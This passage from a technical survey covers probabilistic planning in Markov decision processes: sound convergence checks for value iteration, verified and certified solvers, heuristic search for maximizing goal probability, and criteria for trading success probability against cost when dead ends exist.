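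4. If all values rise, or the upper bound falls below the lower one, reject the guess, reduce the tolerance and return to step 1, continuing from the current values.

The check in step 3 works because a sweep preserves order. If each value in one set is at or below the corresponding value in another, this is still true after a sweep of both. Value iteration from 0 starts at or below the guess. If sweeping the guess raises none of its values, the values computed from 0 stay at or below the guess, and so do the correct values to which they converge.

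For the lock, a sweep turns x into 0.001 + 0.998x, which is larger than x exactly when x is below 0.5. When the usual rule stops at 0.4995, adding 0.000001 gives a guess that is still below 0.5, so the next sweep raises it and the algorithm continues.

The check also works without merging end components. In the two rooms, a guess of 0.75 passes, since walking keeps it at 0.75 and the hatch gives only 0.7. The guess is a false solution of the Bellman equation, but it is a correct upper bound on 0.7. Hartmanns and Kaminski's example also contains an end component. The start state's correct value is 0.5, and value iteration with a tolerance of 0.05 stops at 0.42. Adding the tolerance gives a guess of 0.47, which rises to 0.476, so the algorithm rejects it. After five more sweeps the value is about 0.474, and the new guess of 0.524 falls to 0.519. No other state's guess rises, which proves the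 upper bound.

Optimistic value iteration takes longer when more of its guesses fail, and in difficult cases it can be slower than interval iteration. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the idea by guessing the value of a single state and then determining whether the guess is too high or too low, which at least halves that state's interval.

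### Extending sound value iteration to end components

Sound value iteration divides by 1 − Q, so it fails if the agent can stay undecided forever. For example, a robot that keeps walking between the two rooms has R = 0 and Q = 1 for every k, which makes the divisor 0. Merging solves this in an MDP but not in a game, and Azeem and colleagues wanted a method that works for both. They could not use deflating directly, because it lowers the upper bounds of individual states, and sound value iteration doesn't store those bounds. It stores R and Q for each state and a single u for all states.

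Their algorithm looks for the best exit from each end component, judged by R + Qu, and makes the agent take it. It then removes the state with that exit and repeats the search in the smaller end components that remain. A second change keeps a state's old values for a round whenever an update would raise its upper bound. Without this change, the algorithm never finishes on one of their examples, where two states alternate in having Q = 1. Azeem and colleagues prove that the new version always stops with an answer within the chosen precision.

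Their experiments count iterations because the program is a prototype. On a small game with a loop like the lock's, interval iteration needed 685 iterations and the new algorithm needed 2. Across 40 games, each method needed fewer iterations than the other on 10, and they tied on 20. The full version of the paper adds MDP benchmarks. Of the 13 that graph analysis alone could not solve, sound value iteration needed fewer iterations on 7, the same number on 5 and more on 1. The largest improvement was from 215 iterations to 22, on a model of a network protocol. On two of the slowest models, with around 10,000 iterations each, it saved only 8% and 20%. The method seems worth using mainly for models in which the agent keeps returning to the same few states.

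### Rounding errors and verified code

All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but most solvers use binary floating-point numbers, which cannot represent even 0.001 exactly. Rounding to the nearest available number can push a lower bound slightly above the correct value.

*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) uses directed rounding instead. The program rounds down every operation on a lower bound and rounds up every operation on an upper bound. It also stores each transition probability as two numbers, one rounded down and one rounded up. Rounding can then widen the interval, but the interval always contains the correct value.

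They also used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that their low-level code computes correct bounds. Proofs on paper and ordinary testing can miss errors. For example, they report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a small omission that matters on only 1 of 78 models in a standard benchmark set. An existing implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards also fails to converge on some inputs.

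Kohlen and colleagues built the verified code into the model checker mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark instances with between one million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as the unverified versions and always reached a precision of one in a million. There is no proof that it will do so on other models, because with directed rounding the bounds may stop moving before they meet. The code that reads the model and merges end components is still unverified, and an error there could invalidate the result.

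### Certificates that another program can check

A designer can also check a solver's answer instead of verifying the solver. For the lock, suppose a solver gives the bounds 0.499999 and 0.500001. One sweep for each bound raises the lower bound slightly and lowers the upper bound slightly, which confirms both. Interval iteration took 6,555 sweeps to find them.

Chatterjee and colleagues developed such certificates for all finite MDPs. An upper bound needs only the values, and the check is the same as in optimistic value iteration. A lower bound also needs the distances to the goal described in the previous section, because without them a false solution could pass. The checker uses exact fractions, so it detects even tiny rounding errors. With ordinary rounding, interval iteration produced many invalid certificates. Directed rounding and blending each new value with a small share of the old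 one both helped. Blending keeps the values moving in one direction. The best variant used directed rounding and blended in 5% of the old value.

Either this variant or an exact algorithm solved and certified 396 benchmark instances, about nine in ten. With certification, the exact algorithm usually took at most twice as long as without it, and interval iteration usually took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Most models with up to 100,000 states took less than a minute, while those with more than 10 million usually exceeded the 15-minute limit. The verified checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states. The certificates also exposed bugs in Storm while Chatterjee and colleagues were adding the feature.

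An older kind, the Farkas certificate, comes from linear programming. It proves only that the start state's probability meets one given bound, while the newer kind covers every state. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains this difference and gives a modified Farkas certificate that also covers every state.

With certificates, developers can keep improving the solver without redoing any proofs. But the checker has to read the whole model, which Kohlen and colleagues expect to limit its speed. Neither certificates nor verified code guard against errors in the model.

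### Precision when success is almost certain

An absolute error of 0.001 makes little difference when the success probability is about 0.5, but near 1 it can hide large differences in the failure rate. For example, a result of 0.9995 ± 0.001 is consistent with success probabilities of both 0.999 and 0.9999. Over a million missions, that is the difference between about 1,000 failures and about 100.

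The unsafe stopping rule can cause an error of this size even with a tolerance of one in a million. Suppose the lock still opens with probability 0.001 per attempt but breaks with probability 0.0000001. The robot then fails with probability 0.0001. Value iteration stops at about 0.9989, which implies a failure probability of 0.0011, eleven times the true value.

Some solvers offer a relative precision, but they apply it to the success probability. Near 1 this changes almost nothing, since 0.1% of 0.999 is still about 0.001. The designer needs a relative bound on the failure probability. If the success probability lies between L and U, the failure probability lies between 1 − U and 1 − L, and the solver can stop when

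$$U - L \le \delta\,(1 - U).$$

With δ = 0.1, the larger failure estimate is then at most 10% above the smaller one. Success bounds of 0.9998 and 0.99992 are only 0.00012 apart, but the failure probabilities, 0.0002 and 0.00008, differ by a factor of 2.5. To pass this test, the success bounds must be within about 0.00001 of each other when the failure probability is 0.0001, and within about a ten-billionth when it is a billionth. The default tolerance of one in a million would be far too coarse for the second case, even with a sound algorithm.

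When the failure probability is very small, it is better to compute it directly, by merging end components and then minimizing the probability of ending in the failure state. Standard double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is lost if only the success probability is stored. The failure probability itself can be stored to about 16 significant digits.

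The relative test never succeeds if the true failure probability is 0, because 1 − U is then 0. The solver should therefore first find the states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1. These states depend only on which transitions are possible, so a graph search can identify them exactly.

A relative bound is worth the extra computation when the designer compares policies that all rarely fail, when the agent will run many times, or when the expected damage from failures affects the decision. To check a fixed requirement, such as a success probability of at least 0.99, the solver can stop as soon as the lower bound reaches 0.99 or the upper bound falls below it, even if the two bounds are still far apart.

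## Searching problems too large to enumerate

Value iteration has to list every state before it can start, and many planning problems have too many states to list. Planners describe a state by the values of several variables, so each new variable multiplies the number of states. Suppose a warehouse robot can leave through the exit by pressing a button, and can also switch any of 20 lamps on or off. The lamps alone give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, although the robot only has to press the button to leave.

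Heuristic search looks for the best policy from one start state while trying to avoid visiting most other states. When it first reaches a state, it assigns an optimistic estimate of the probability of reaching the goal from there. It then follows the actions that currently look best and revises the estimates along the way, as in FRET's find-and-revise step. The estimates have to be optimistic because an estimate that is too low could make the search discard the best action.

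Even a crude estimate can rule out a large region. Suppose that dashing on the icy ramp now leads to a hall with thousands of states instead of the dock with probability 0.7, and still leads into the stairwell with probability 0.3. If the search gives the hall the value 1 and the stairwell 0, dashing is worth at most 0.7. The estimate for creeping starts at 0.9 and falls toward 0.8, so it stays above 0.7, and the search never enters the hall.

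### Recognizing dead ends

Good estimates of success probability are scarce. When *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) surveyed the field, the best known option was to assign 0 to states that a planner can recognize as dead ends and 1 to all others.

A planner can recognize many dead ends by assuming that it can choose the outcome of every random action. It replaces each random action with several deterministic ones, one per outcome, and checks whether any sequence of them leads to the goal. If none does, the state is a dead end. An exact check may take too long, so planners use faster tests that can miss a dead end but never flag a state wrongly. Two of them, hmax and LM-cut, compute a lower bound on the cost of reaching the goal under the same assumption. If the bound is infinite, the state is a dead end. The tests find more dead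 ends when the agent has a fixed budget. For example, a robot with 5 units of charge left cannot succeed if the bound is 6 units.

These tests ignore the probabilities. A state from which the agent succeeds once in a thousand tries still gets the estimate 1.

A planner can also improve its dead-end test during the search. *Conflict-Driven Learning in AI Planning State-Space Search* (Steinmetz, 2022) develops methods that refine the test after it misses a dead end, so that it recognizes that state and others like it.

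### Why certain success can slow the search

Kolobov and colleagues (2012) compared two methods on 21 competition problems. One used FRET to maximize success probability, then minimized cost among the policies that achieved that maximum. The other assigned a penalty of 500 to failure and minimized expected cost. Both found equally good policies, but the penalty method was at least ten times as fast, with the greatest advantage on problems where success was certain. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed its running time by a factor of at most 1.5.

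If no state is a dead end, the initial estimate of 1 is already correct everywhere, but FRET still has to build the graph of all best-rated actions to rule out a false solution. Every action ties when every state has the value 1, so in the warehouse the graph covers more than a million lamp settings. The penalty method avoids most of these ties because switching a lamp adds cost and achieves nothing. Kolobov and colleagues add that ordinary shortest-path search gains speed by assuming that some policy is certain to reach the goal, whereas FRET proves it.

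The slowdown can also occur when success is not certain. Kolobov and colleagues saw it, to a lesser extent, on problems with unavoidable dead ends, because the graph of tied actions can be large there too. If the warehouse button jams permanently with probability 0.1, the best success probability is 0.9 for every lamp setting, so all the ties remain. In a one-way corridor to the exit, success is certain, but there is only one policy to check.

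FRET-π, a variant by Steinmetz and colleagues, leaves most of the tied actions out of the graph. It looks for traps only among the actions the current policy selects, one per state. If the policy selects the button in the warehouse, the graph has two states. This check is sufficient because the values are never below the true maximum, and a policy without traps achieves the values the search has converged to.

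One of their test problems comes from Zenotravel, a domain where success is always certain. *Pattern Databases for Goal-Probability Maximization in Probabilistic Planning* (Klößner, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) later left the domain out of its tests for that reason. With no dead-end detection, the original FRET visited about 309,000 states on this problem, as many as value iteration. FRET-π visited 2,700 and cut the time from 7 seconds to 0.2.

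FRET-π can also be much slower than the original FRET. If the selected actions switch one lamp on and off forever, FRET-π removes that trap, searches again and may get stuck on the next lamp. The original would find all these traps at once. On four problems from NoMystery, a delivery domain, FRET-π needed more than 20,000 rounds on average, against 11 for the original. It visited a sixth as many states but took about 630 seconds, against 130 for the original and 20 for value iteration. Steinmetz's thesis includes search algorithms that handle traps during the search, without FRET's repeated rounds.

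### How much the search saves

Steinmetz and colleagues tested these methods on 1,089 problems drawn from planning competitions, planning with limited resources, and simulated attacks on computer networks. Each run had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

Most of the problems have no cycles, so the agent can never return to an earlier state, for example because every action uses up part of a budget. These problems contain no traps, so they do not require FRET. The table gives the number of problems for which each method found the exact maximum. The search algorithm is LRTDP, which simulates runs from the start state, updates values along them and marks states as solved once their values have settled.

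| Problems | Method | Solved without dead-end detection | Solved with dead-end detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 925 without cycles | Value iteration | 546 | 658 |
| 925 without cycles | LRTDP | 581 | 718 |
| 164 with cycles | Value iteration | 81 | 83 |
| 164 with cycles | LRTDP with original FRET | 81 | 84 |
| 164 with cycles | LRTDP with FRET-π | 96 | 105 |

On the problems without cycles, dead-end detection helped more than switching from value iteration to search. An earlier comparison by Kolobov and colleagues had not separated the two effects, because it used dead-end detection with FRET but not with value iteration. On a set of exploding blocksworld problems, FRET solved six and value iteration solved four. When Steinmetz and colleagues added a dead-end test to value iteration, it also solved six. FRET-π with the same test solved 14.

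Search often visited a tenth as many states as value iteration, and occasionally a thousandth, but it was not always faster, because it may update the same state many times. On a problem without cycles, value iteration can work backward from the final states and update each state only once.

### Estimates that use the probabilities

Klößner and colleagues developed estimates that can lie between 0 and 1. Their method, a pattern database, solves a simplified problem exactly. The planner keeps a few variables, called the pattern, and drops every condition and effect that involves the others. Dropping them never makes the goal harder to reach, so the success probability in the simplified problem is an upper bound on the success probability in the original. The planner computes this bound for every state of the simplified problem, stores the results in a table and looks them up during the search.

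In their example, a truck has to deliver a package along two roads in a row. Each road is open with probability 0.8 and otherwise permanently blocked, so the best success probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A dead-end test gives the start state an estimate of 1. A pattern with the truck, the package and the first road gives 0.8, as does the same pattern with the second road in place of the first. Multiplying the two pattern estimates gives the exact answer.

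The product of the patterns' probabilities is not always an upper bound on the true success probability. Suppose a single coin flip sets two variables, either both correctly or both wrongly. Each variable alone gives 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the true probability is 0.5. Klößner and colleagues prove that the product is a valid upper bound if every action is random in at most one of the patterns. An action that either has one particular effect or changes nothing doesn't count as random, since the agent can repeat it until it works. The two road patterns meet this condition. The first does not record whether the second road is blocked, so in that small problem the truck can keep trying the second road until it gets through.

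Merging states to simplify an MDP is usually difficult because the merged states may have different transition probabilities. Dropping variables avoids this problem. *Projection Abstractions in Planning Under the Lenses of Abstractions for MDPs* (2024) attributes this advantage to the planning language, in which an action's effects do not depend on the state where the agent takes it. A planner can therefore build the smaller problem directly from the problem description, without listing the original states.

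Klößner and colleagues compared four kinds of estimates on 2,076 problems. The pattern databases in this table use at most three variables per pattern. One version only detects dead ends, and the other also uses the probabilities and multiplies estimates where this is safe.

| Problems | Estimate 1 everywhere | hmax | Patterns, dead ends only | Patterns with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,542 without cycles | 897 | 856 | 981 | 994 |
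| 174 with cycles, mostly from competitions | 81 | 101 | 95 | 96 |
| 360 with cycles and limited resources | 166 | 197 | 222 | 222 |

Most of the improvement came from recognizing more dead ends. The probabilities made a larger difference in the simulated network attacks, where different patterns can cover different exploits. The average number of states generated there fell from 20 million with dead-end detection to 4 million with the smallest probability estimate, and to 0.6 million with products of estimates. Larger patterns are not always better. With four variables per pattern, the probability version solved 273 of the 360 resource problems but only 949 of the 1,542 problems without cycles, because building the tables and working out which estimates to multiply took longer.

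### Settling for less than the exact maximum

A designer may not need the exact maximum. Steinmetz and colleagues also consider two weaker objectives:

- **AtLeastProb:** find a policy whose success probability is at least a threshold θ, or prove that none exists.
- **ApproxProb:** find a policy whose success probability is within δ of the maximum.

For both, the search can keep a lower bound as well as the optimistic upper bound and stop as soon as the bounds at the start state answer the question. Stopping early let the planners solve 8% more problems with a threshold of 0.2 and 7% more with 0.9. Thresholds in between were generally harder, because neither bound gives an answer quickly.

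The network attacks were an exception. A defender may want to know whether an attacker can reach a customer database with probability above 0.01. Attacks in the test set seldom succeeded, so the search could quickly show that the probability was below 0.2, but took much longer to show that it was below 0.1.

Finding a good policy and proving that no better one exists can call for different algorithms. A simple depth-first search that kept only a lower bound found an optimal policy sooner than LRTDP on 56% of the problems that both solved, excluding very easy ones. On average, it took about two-thirds as long as LRTDP. But without an upper bound, it usually had to explore every reachable state to confirm that the policy was optimal.

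### Choosing a method

If all reachable states fit in memory, value iteration with dead-end detection is a good first choice. On the problems without cycles that it could solve, it was often faster than search. It also combines easily with the sound stopping rules described earlier. Steinmetz and colleagues used an unsafe rule for their searches on problems with cycles, stopping when the values barely changed.

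For larger problems without cycles, LRTDP with LM-cut or a pattern database is the better choice. Both estimates are more useful when the budget is fixed. For problems with cycles, FRET-π is usually better than the original FRET, but a designer should watch the number of rounds and switch methods if it reaches the thousands. The hmax test, which takes little compute, did best on the mostly standard competition problems with cycles, while pattern databases did better when resources were limited.

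Grouping states that behave identically may shrink a problem with many interchangeable parts enough to make search unnecessary. Steinmetz and colleagues ran value iteration on such groups. They solved a triangular version of the tireworld up to a side length of 74, although the standard test problems stop at 20. On many other problems, computing the groups took too long, and the method solved only 564 of the 925 acyclic problems.

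When the agent must also keep its expected use of fuel or money below a limit, *I-Dual* (Trevizan and colleagues, 2017) searches using the linear program that counts visits. It builds the program step by step, which was up to 100 times as fast as solving the whole program at once. It is less suitable for plain MAXPROB. In tests by Klößner and colleagues, it solved at most 514 of the 1,542 problems without cycles, while ordinary search with an estimate of 1 for every state solved 897.

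## Choosing the cheapest of the safest policies

Many policies may attain the highest success probability, and MAXPROB does not rank them, though some can take far more steps than others. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) measures this difference on Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. On one grid, the policy returned by the model checker Storm takes 345 steps on average when it reaches the target, while another policy with the same success probability takes 34. Under Storm's policy, the robot circles in one part of the grid until it happens to slip out. MAXPROB does not penalize this because it ignores the number of steps.

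On 100 random grids, Storm's policy took at least twice as long as the fastest equally safe policy in nine cases out of ten. It took at least ten times as long on 69% of the grids and at least 1,000 times as long on 23%. On one grid with a best success probability of 0.91, Storm's policy averaged about 149,358 steps, while the fastest equally safe policy averaged about 13.

The fastest of the safest policies does not always take the shortest route. On the first grid, a 10-step path leads to the target, but at one point a robot that tries to move right may slip into a hole below. Under the 34-step policy, the robot instead moves up and back at that point until a harmless slip takes it to the right.

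The usual solution is the lexicographic criterion, which maximizes success probability first and uses cost only to break ties, so even a tiny gain in probability outweighs any increase in cost. When some runs fail, the designer must also decide whether to count their costs.

### Counting only successful runs

*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) introduced the S3P criterion, which selects, among the policies with the highest success probability, one that minimizes the average cost of the runs that reach the goal. In the same year, Kolobov and colleagues published nearly the same criterion under the name iSSPUDE, a shortest path problem with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty for reaching them. They give the example of Everest climbers who choose, among the routes with the best chance of reaching the top, the one on which a successful climb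 costs least. S3P covers more problems, because iSSPUDE requires the expected cost to be infinite for every policy that may fail. If some policy is certain to succeed, both criteria agree with the classical shortest-path problem.

In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, an agent chooses among these actions at the start:

- Action A costs 1. It reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and a fallback state with probability 0.1.
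- Action B has the same outcomes but costs 2.
- Action C pays the agent 1. It reaches the fallback state with probability 0.1 and a dead end with probability 0.9.

From the fallback state, one more step costs 1 and leads to the goal or the dead end with probability 0.5 each. The dead end adds no cost, so ordinary expected costs are finite: 1.1 for A, 2.1 for B and −0.9 for C. Minimizing expected cost therefore selects C, which succeeds with probability 0.05. A and B both succeed with probability 0.95, so S3P excludes C and compares the average costs of successful runs under A and B. A successful run with A costs 1 if it goes straight to the goal and 2 if it passes through the fallback state, so the average is (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2)/0.95 ≈ 1.05. The average for B is about 2.05, so S3P selects A.

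### Turning the problem into an ordinary one

Both 2012 papers find the best policy in two stages, the first for probability and the second for cost. In detail:

1. Compute the highest success probability $P^*(s)$ for every state.
2. Delete the dead ends, and delete every action whose average $\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')P^*(s')$ is below $P^*(s)$.
3. Replace the probabilities of the remaining actions with
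$$T'(s,a,s') = \frac{T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}.$$
4. Solve the result as an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem.

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The new probability of s′ is the probability that the agent moves there, given that it eventually succeeds. The numerator is the probability that it moves to s′ and later succeeds, and the denominator is the probability that it succeeds. For each remaining action, the new probabilities add up to 1 because step 2 kept only actions whose average equals $P^*(s)$.

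In the example, $P^*$ is 0.95 at the start and 0.5 in the fallback state. Action A now reaches the goal with probability 0.9/0.95 ≈ 0.947 and the fallback state with probability 0.1 × 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.053. From the fallback state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.5/0.5 = 1. The expected cost is 1 + 0.053 × 1 ≈ 1.05, as before.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues give a short proof that this works in general. Take a run through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ends at the goal. The change in step 3 multiplies its probability by

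$$\frac{P^*(s_1)}{P^*(s_0)} \times \frac{P^*(s_2)}{P^*(s_1)} \times \cdots \times \frac{P^*(s_n)}{P^*(s_{n-1})} = \frac{1}{P^*(s_0)},$$

because the terms in between cancel and $P^*$ is 1 at the goal. Every successful run becomes more likely by the same factor, so their relative weights stay the same. It follows that a policy with success probability $P^\pi(s_0)$ in the original problem reaches the goal with probability $P^\pi(s_0)/P^*(s_0)$ in the new one. This is 1 exactly when the policy was among the safest to begin with. For those policies, the expected cost in the new problem equals the average cost of a successful run in the original. Both stages take polynomial time.

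The second stage also breaks the tie in the two rooms with the hatch. Step 2 keeps the option of walking back and forth between the rooms, since doing so never lowers the success probability of 0.7. In the new problem, the hatch is certain to lead to the goal. If each action costs 1, leaving through the hatch costs 1 from room *t* and 2 from room *s*, while circling forever has infinite cost. If walking were free, circling would cost nothing and the tie would return. Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that an optimal policy exists for any costs, but for this reason guarantees that the algorithm finds it only when every step outside the goal has a positive cost.

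Objectives such as "never enter a bad state" do not have this difficulty. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that any policy using only the actions left after step 2 is as safe as possible, since there is no goal to put off. A solver can then optimize a second objective, such as the average reward per step on safe runs, without checking for progress.

Step 2 is sensitive to rounding because it keeps an action only if two computed numbers are equal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) handles the same issue for a ranked list of costs by keeping every action within a small slack of the best. The losses from this slack can add up over a run. With a slack of 0.00001 in success probability, an agent that uses the full slack on each of 10,000 steps lowers its success probability by 0.1.

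### Counting what failed runs cost

S3P ignores everything the agent spends on runs that fail. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, proposed to include it. Their criterion, MCMP (minimum cost given maximum probability), also starts from the policies with the highest success probability, but it averages cost over all runs and stops counting when a run hits a dead end. Let C₊ be the average cost of a successful run and C₋ the average cost of a failed run up to the dead end. S3P minimizes C₊, while MCMP minimizes

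$$P^*(s_0)\,C_+ + \big(1-P^*(s_0)\big)\,C_-.$$

The two criteria can rank policies differently. Suppose two policies both succeed with probability 1/3 and have the average costs below. The second policy is better under S3P, and the first is better under MCMP.

| Policy | Successful run (S3P score) | Failed run | All runs (MCMP score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16/3 | 7/3 | 10/3 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 |

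Two ways of drilling a well would produce the same scores. A company can drill at once for 4 and find water with probability 1/3, or first pay 7/3 for a survey, which rules out the site with probability 2/3. If the survey is positive, drilling costs another 3 and is certain to find water. A successful run costs 7/3 + 3 = 16/3 with the survey and 4 without it, so drilling at once is better under S3P. But a company that surveys first drills only a third of the time, so its average cost over all runs is 7/3 + 1/3 × 3 = 10/3. Over 300 sites, both methods yield about 100 wells. Surveying first costs about 1,000 in total, and drilling at once costs 1,200.

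MCMP is therefore the better choice when the cost of every run matters, as with fuel, money or a robot's working hours. S3P is appropriate when the cost matters only if the agent succeeds. For example, a courier might want to minimize the delivery time of parcels that arrive and count lost parcels only as failures. MCMP can also give odd results when failure is a disaster, because a run that fails early has a low total cost. If two routes up Everest offer the same chance of reaching the top and successful climbs cost the same, MCMP ranks the route on which climbers die sooner as better, because they use fewer supplies. S3P ranks the two routes equally.

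### The linear program for MCMP

The solver can compute an MCMP policy with the program that counts visits. As before, x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s, a, G) is the probability that the action leads straight to a goal. After computing $P^*(s_0)$, the solver fixes the success probability at that value and minimizes cost:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C(s,a)$$

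subject to the earlier constraints, under which the agent cannot act in a state more often than it arrives there, and to

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,T(s,a,G) = P^*(s_0).$$

The earlier constraints let the agent give up in any state at no cost. Giving up where success is still possible would reduce the probability of reaching the goal and violate the last constraint, so the agent gives up only in dead ends. If all actions have positive costs, it gives up as soon as it enters one. The program therefore stops adding costs at that point, even if the dead ends are not identified in advance.

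For the well, let x be the expected number of surveys, z the number of drillings after a survey and y the number of drillings without one. The program minimizes 7x/3 + 3z + 4y subject to x + y ≤ 1, z ≤ x/3 and z + y/3 = 1/3. These constraints force x + y = 1 and z = x/3, so the cost is 10x/3 + 4y. The minimum is 10/3, at x = 1 and y = 0.

When costs are positive, the two-stage method for S3P also solves MCMP with a small change. The solver deletes the same actions, but it keeps the original probabilities and treats each dead end as a terminal state with zero cost.

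### Speed and simpler alternatives

Trevizan and colleagues solve MCMP problems with heuristic search methods based on counting visits. In their experiments, these methods were up to about ten times as fast as the previous state of the art.

Discounting is a simpler way to keep costs finite when there are dead ends. It multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is below 1, so even an endless series of costs has a finite sum. Teichteil-Königsbuch found that minimizing discounted cost gave the same policies as S3P on triangle tireworld when γ was above 0.95 and on exploding blocksworld when γ was above 0.3. In both problems all dead ends cost the same, so a large enough γ makes every failure equally unattractive. However, the designer cannot know in advance how large γ has to be.

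To show what happens when dead ends have different costs, Teichteil-Königsbuch built a grid with two routes to a treasure. In one version, doors may close permanently behind the agent, and moving afterwards costs more on the safer route. Minimizing discounted cost then failed to achieve the highest success probability. In the other version, the treasure may vanish as the agent passes a door, with equal probability on both routes. Minimizing discounted cost then achieved the highest success probability, but by a route that cost much more in successful runs, because it reduced the cost of moves made after the treasure had vanished. S3P and MCMP avoid this problem because neither counts costs after a dead end. The S3P algorithm was also the fastest method on the grids, although the largest problem in the study had only 247 states.

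### Robots with more than two priorities

Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, plan for a robot that has to visit a set of rooms, some of which may turn out to be inaccessible. Under S3P or MCMP, one locked door makes the task a dead end, and the robot has no reason to visit the other rooms. They therefore add progress as a second priority. The robot first maximizes the probability of finishing the task, then its progress if it cannot finish, and only then minimizes expected time or cost. In *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, the same team gives a form of value iteration that optimizes the three objectives in that order. Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, built the approach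 into a planning framework that represents the robot's map as a network of locations.

*Time-Optimal Navigation in Uncertain Environments with High-Level Specifications* (2021) applies the two-level rule to robots that can observe only part of their surroundings. Finding an exact solution is infeasible in this setting, so the method approximates the best policy and maximizes a lower bound on its probability of success.

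Much the same method works for longer lists of goals. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) takes several targets in order of importance and, for each one, removes the actions that do not maximize the probability of reaching it. The paper also adds a condition that must hold on every possible run, and then a best policy may not exist. Suppose a robot must visit its charger on every run but should first try to open a jammed door, which opens with probability 0.5 per attempt. Any policy that gives up after a fixed number of attempts can be improved by allowing one more. A robot that keeps trying until the door opens will succeed with probability 1, but it never visits the charger on the one run where every attempt fails.

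*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward can express a set of preferences, so the agent needs a list of values compared in order. Such problems still have a policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state, which problems with a hard limit on expected cost do not always have.

Grover and colleagues use this kind of accounting to measure how many disturbances, such as gusts that push a drone off course, an adversary needs on average to make a policy miss its required success probability. They find their problem closer to MCMP than to iSSPUDE, because a disturbance counts even on runs where the drone still succeeds. The adversary only has to cause failure often enough, so their linear program requires a fixed probability of failure instead of the highest possible one. The attack that needs the fewest disturbances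 on average may therefore be randomized. In one example, it always disturbs the agent in one state and does so with probability 0.2 in another, for an average of 1.1 disturbances.

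## Accepting a lower success probability to save cost

In an example from Trevizan and colleagues, a factory can give a job to a robot, which succeeds with probability 0.90, or to a person, who succeeds with probability 0.95 but costs much more. The lexicographic criterion always selects the person. A factory that can put a price D on a failed job can instead compare expected total costs, which are 90 + 0.1D for the robot and 475 + 0.05D for the person. These are equal at D = 7,700, so the robot is the better choice if a failed job costs less than that.

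In general, suppose one policy has success probability P and expected cost C before any penalty, and another has a lower success probability P′ and a lower cost C′. The break-even penalty is

$$D = \frac{C - C'}{P - P'}.$$

This is the extra cost per unit of added success probability. If the person cost the same but succeeded with probability only 0.9005, the break-even penalty would be 770,000.

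### Giving up at a price

Kolobov and colleagues point out two problems with charging D whenever the agent enters a dead end. The dead ends are not known in advance, and a state with some chance of success can have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose D is 100, and the only action in some state costs 10.1, reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost of this state is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, while a dead end costs 100. A similar state exists for any other value of D.

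They therefore allow the agent to give up in any state. Giving up costs D and ends the run, so no state can cost more than D:

$$J(s) = \min\Big\{ D,\ \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,J(s') \Big] \Big\}.$$

This is the same as adding an action to every state that costs D and leads to the goal with certainty. A proper policy then always exists, so the problem becomes a classical stochastic shortest path problem, and value iteration converges from any starting values. The planner doesn't have to identify the dead ends first, because giving up has the lowest expected cost there. The designer still has to compute the policy's real success probability separately, counting every run in which the agent gives up as a failure.

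On the icy ramp with the elevator, each attempt to dash or creep costs 1, and the elevator costs 6. The expected cost is 1 + 0.3D for dashing and 2 + 0.2D for creeping, so the best choice depends on the penalty D as follows.

| Penalty D | Cheapest choice at the top | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.43 | give up | 0 |
| 1.43 to 10 | dash | 0.7 |
| 10 to 20 | creep | 0.8 |
| above 20 | take the elevator | 1 |

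With a penalty of 1, the robot gives up even though the elevator is certain to reach the dock. This is reasonable if D is what the goal is worth. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers only on the day of a concert that they have an expensive ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there on time. A regular flight with a layover is much cheaper, but they may miss the connection. Missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so the regular flight is the better choice, and if even that costs too much, they should stay at home. But if a designer picked D only to keep the expected costs finite, the agent may abandon goals the designer wanted it to reach.

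With the penalty, policies with very different success probabilities can also have the same expected cost. In another example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with probability 0.5 each, and another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With D = 4, the first has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second. A solver may return either policy, so the agent may succeed every time or only half the time.

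Trevizan and colleagues show how sensitive the success probability can be to the penalty D, using a tireworld problem with a limited budget. A penalty of 25 gives a success probability of 0.45 and a penalty of 50 gives 0.64, while the highest achievable probability is 0.66. The designer cannot tell these probabilities from the value of D alone.

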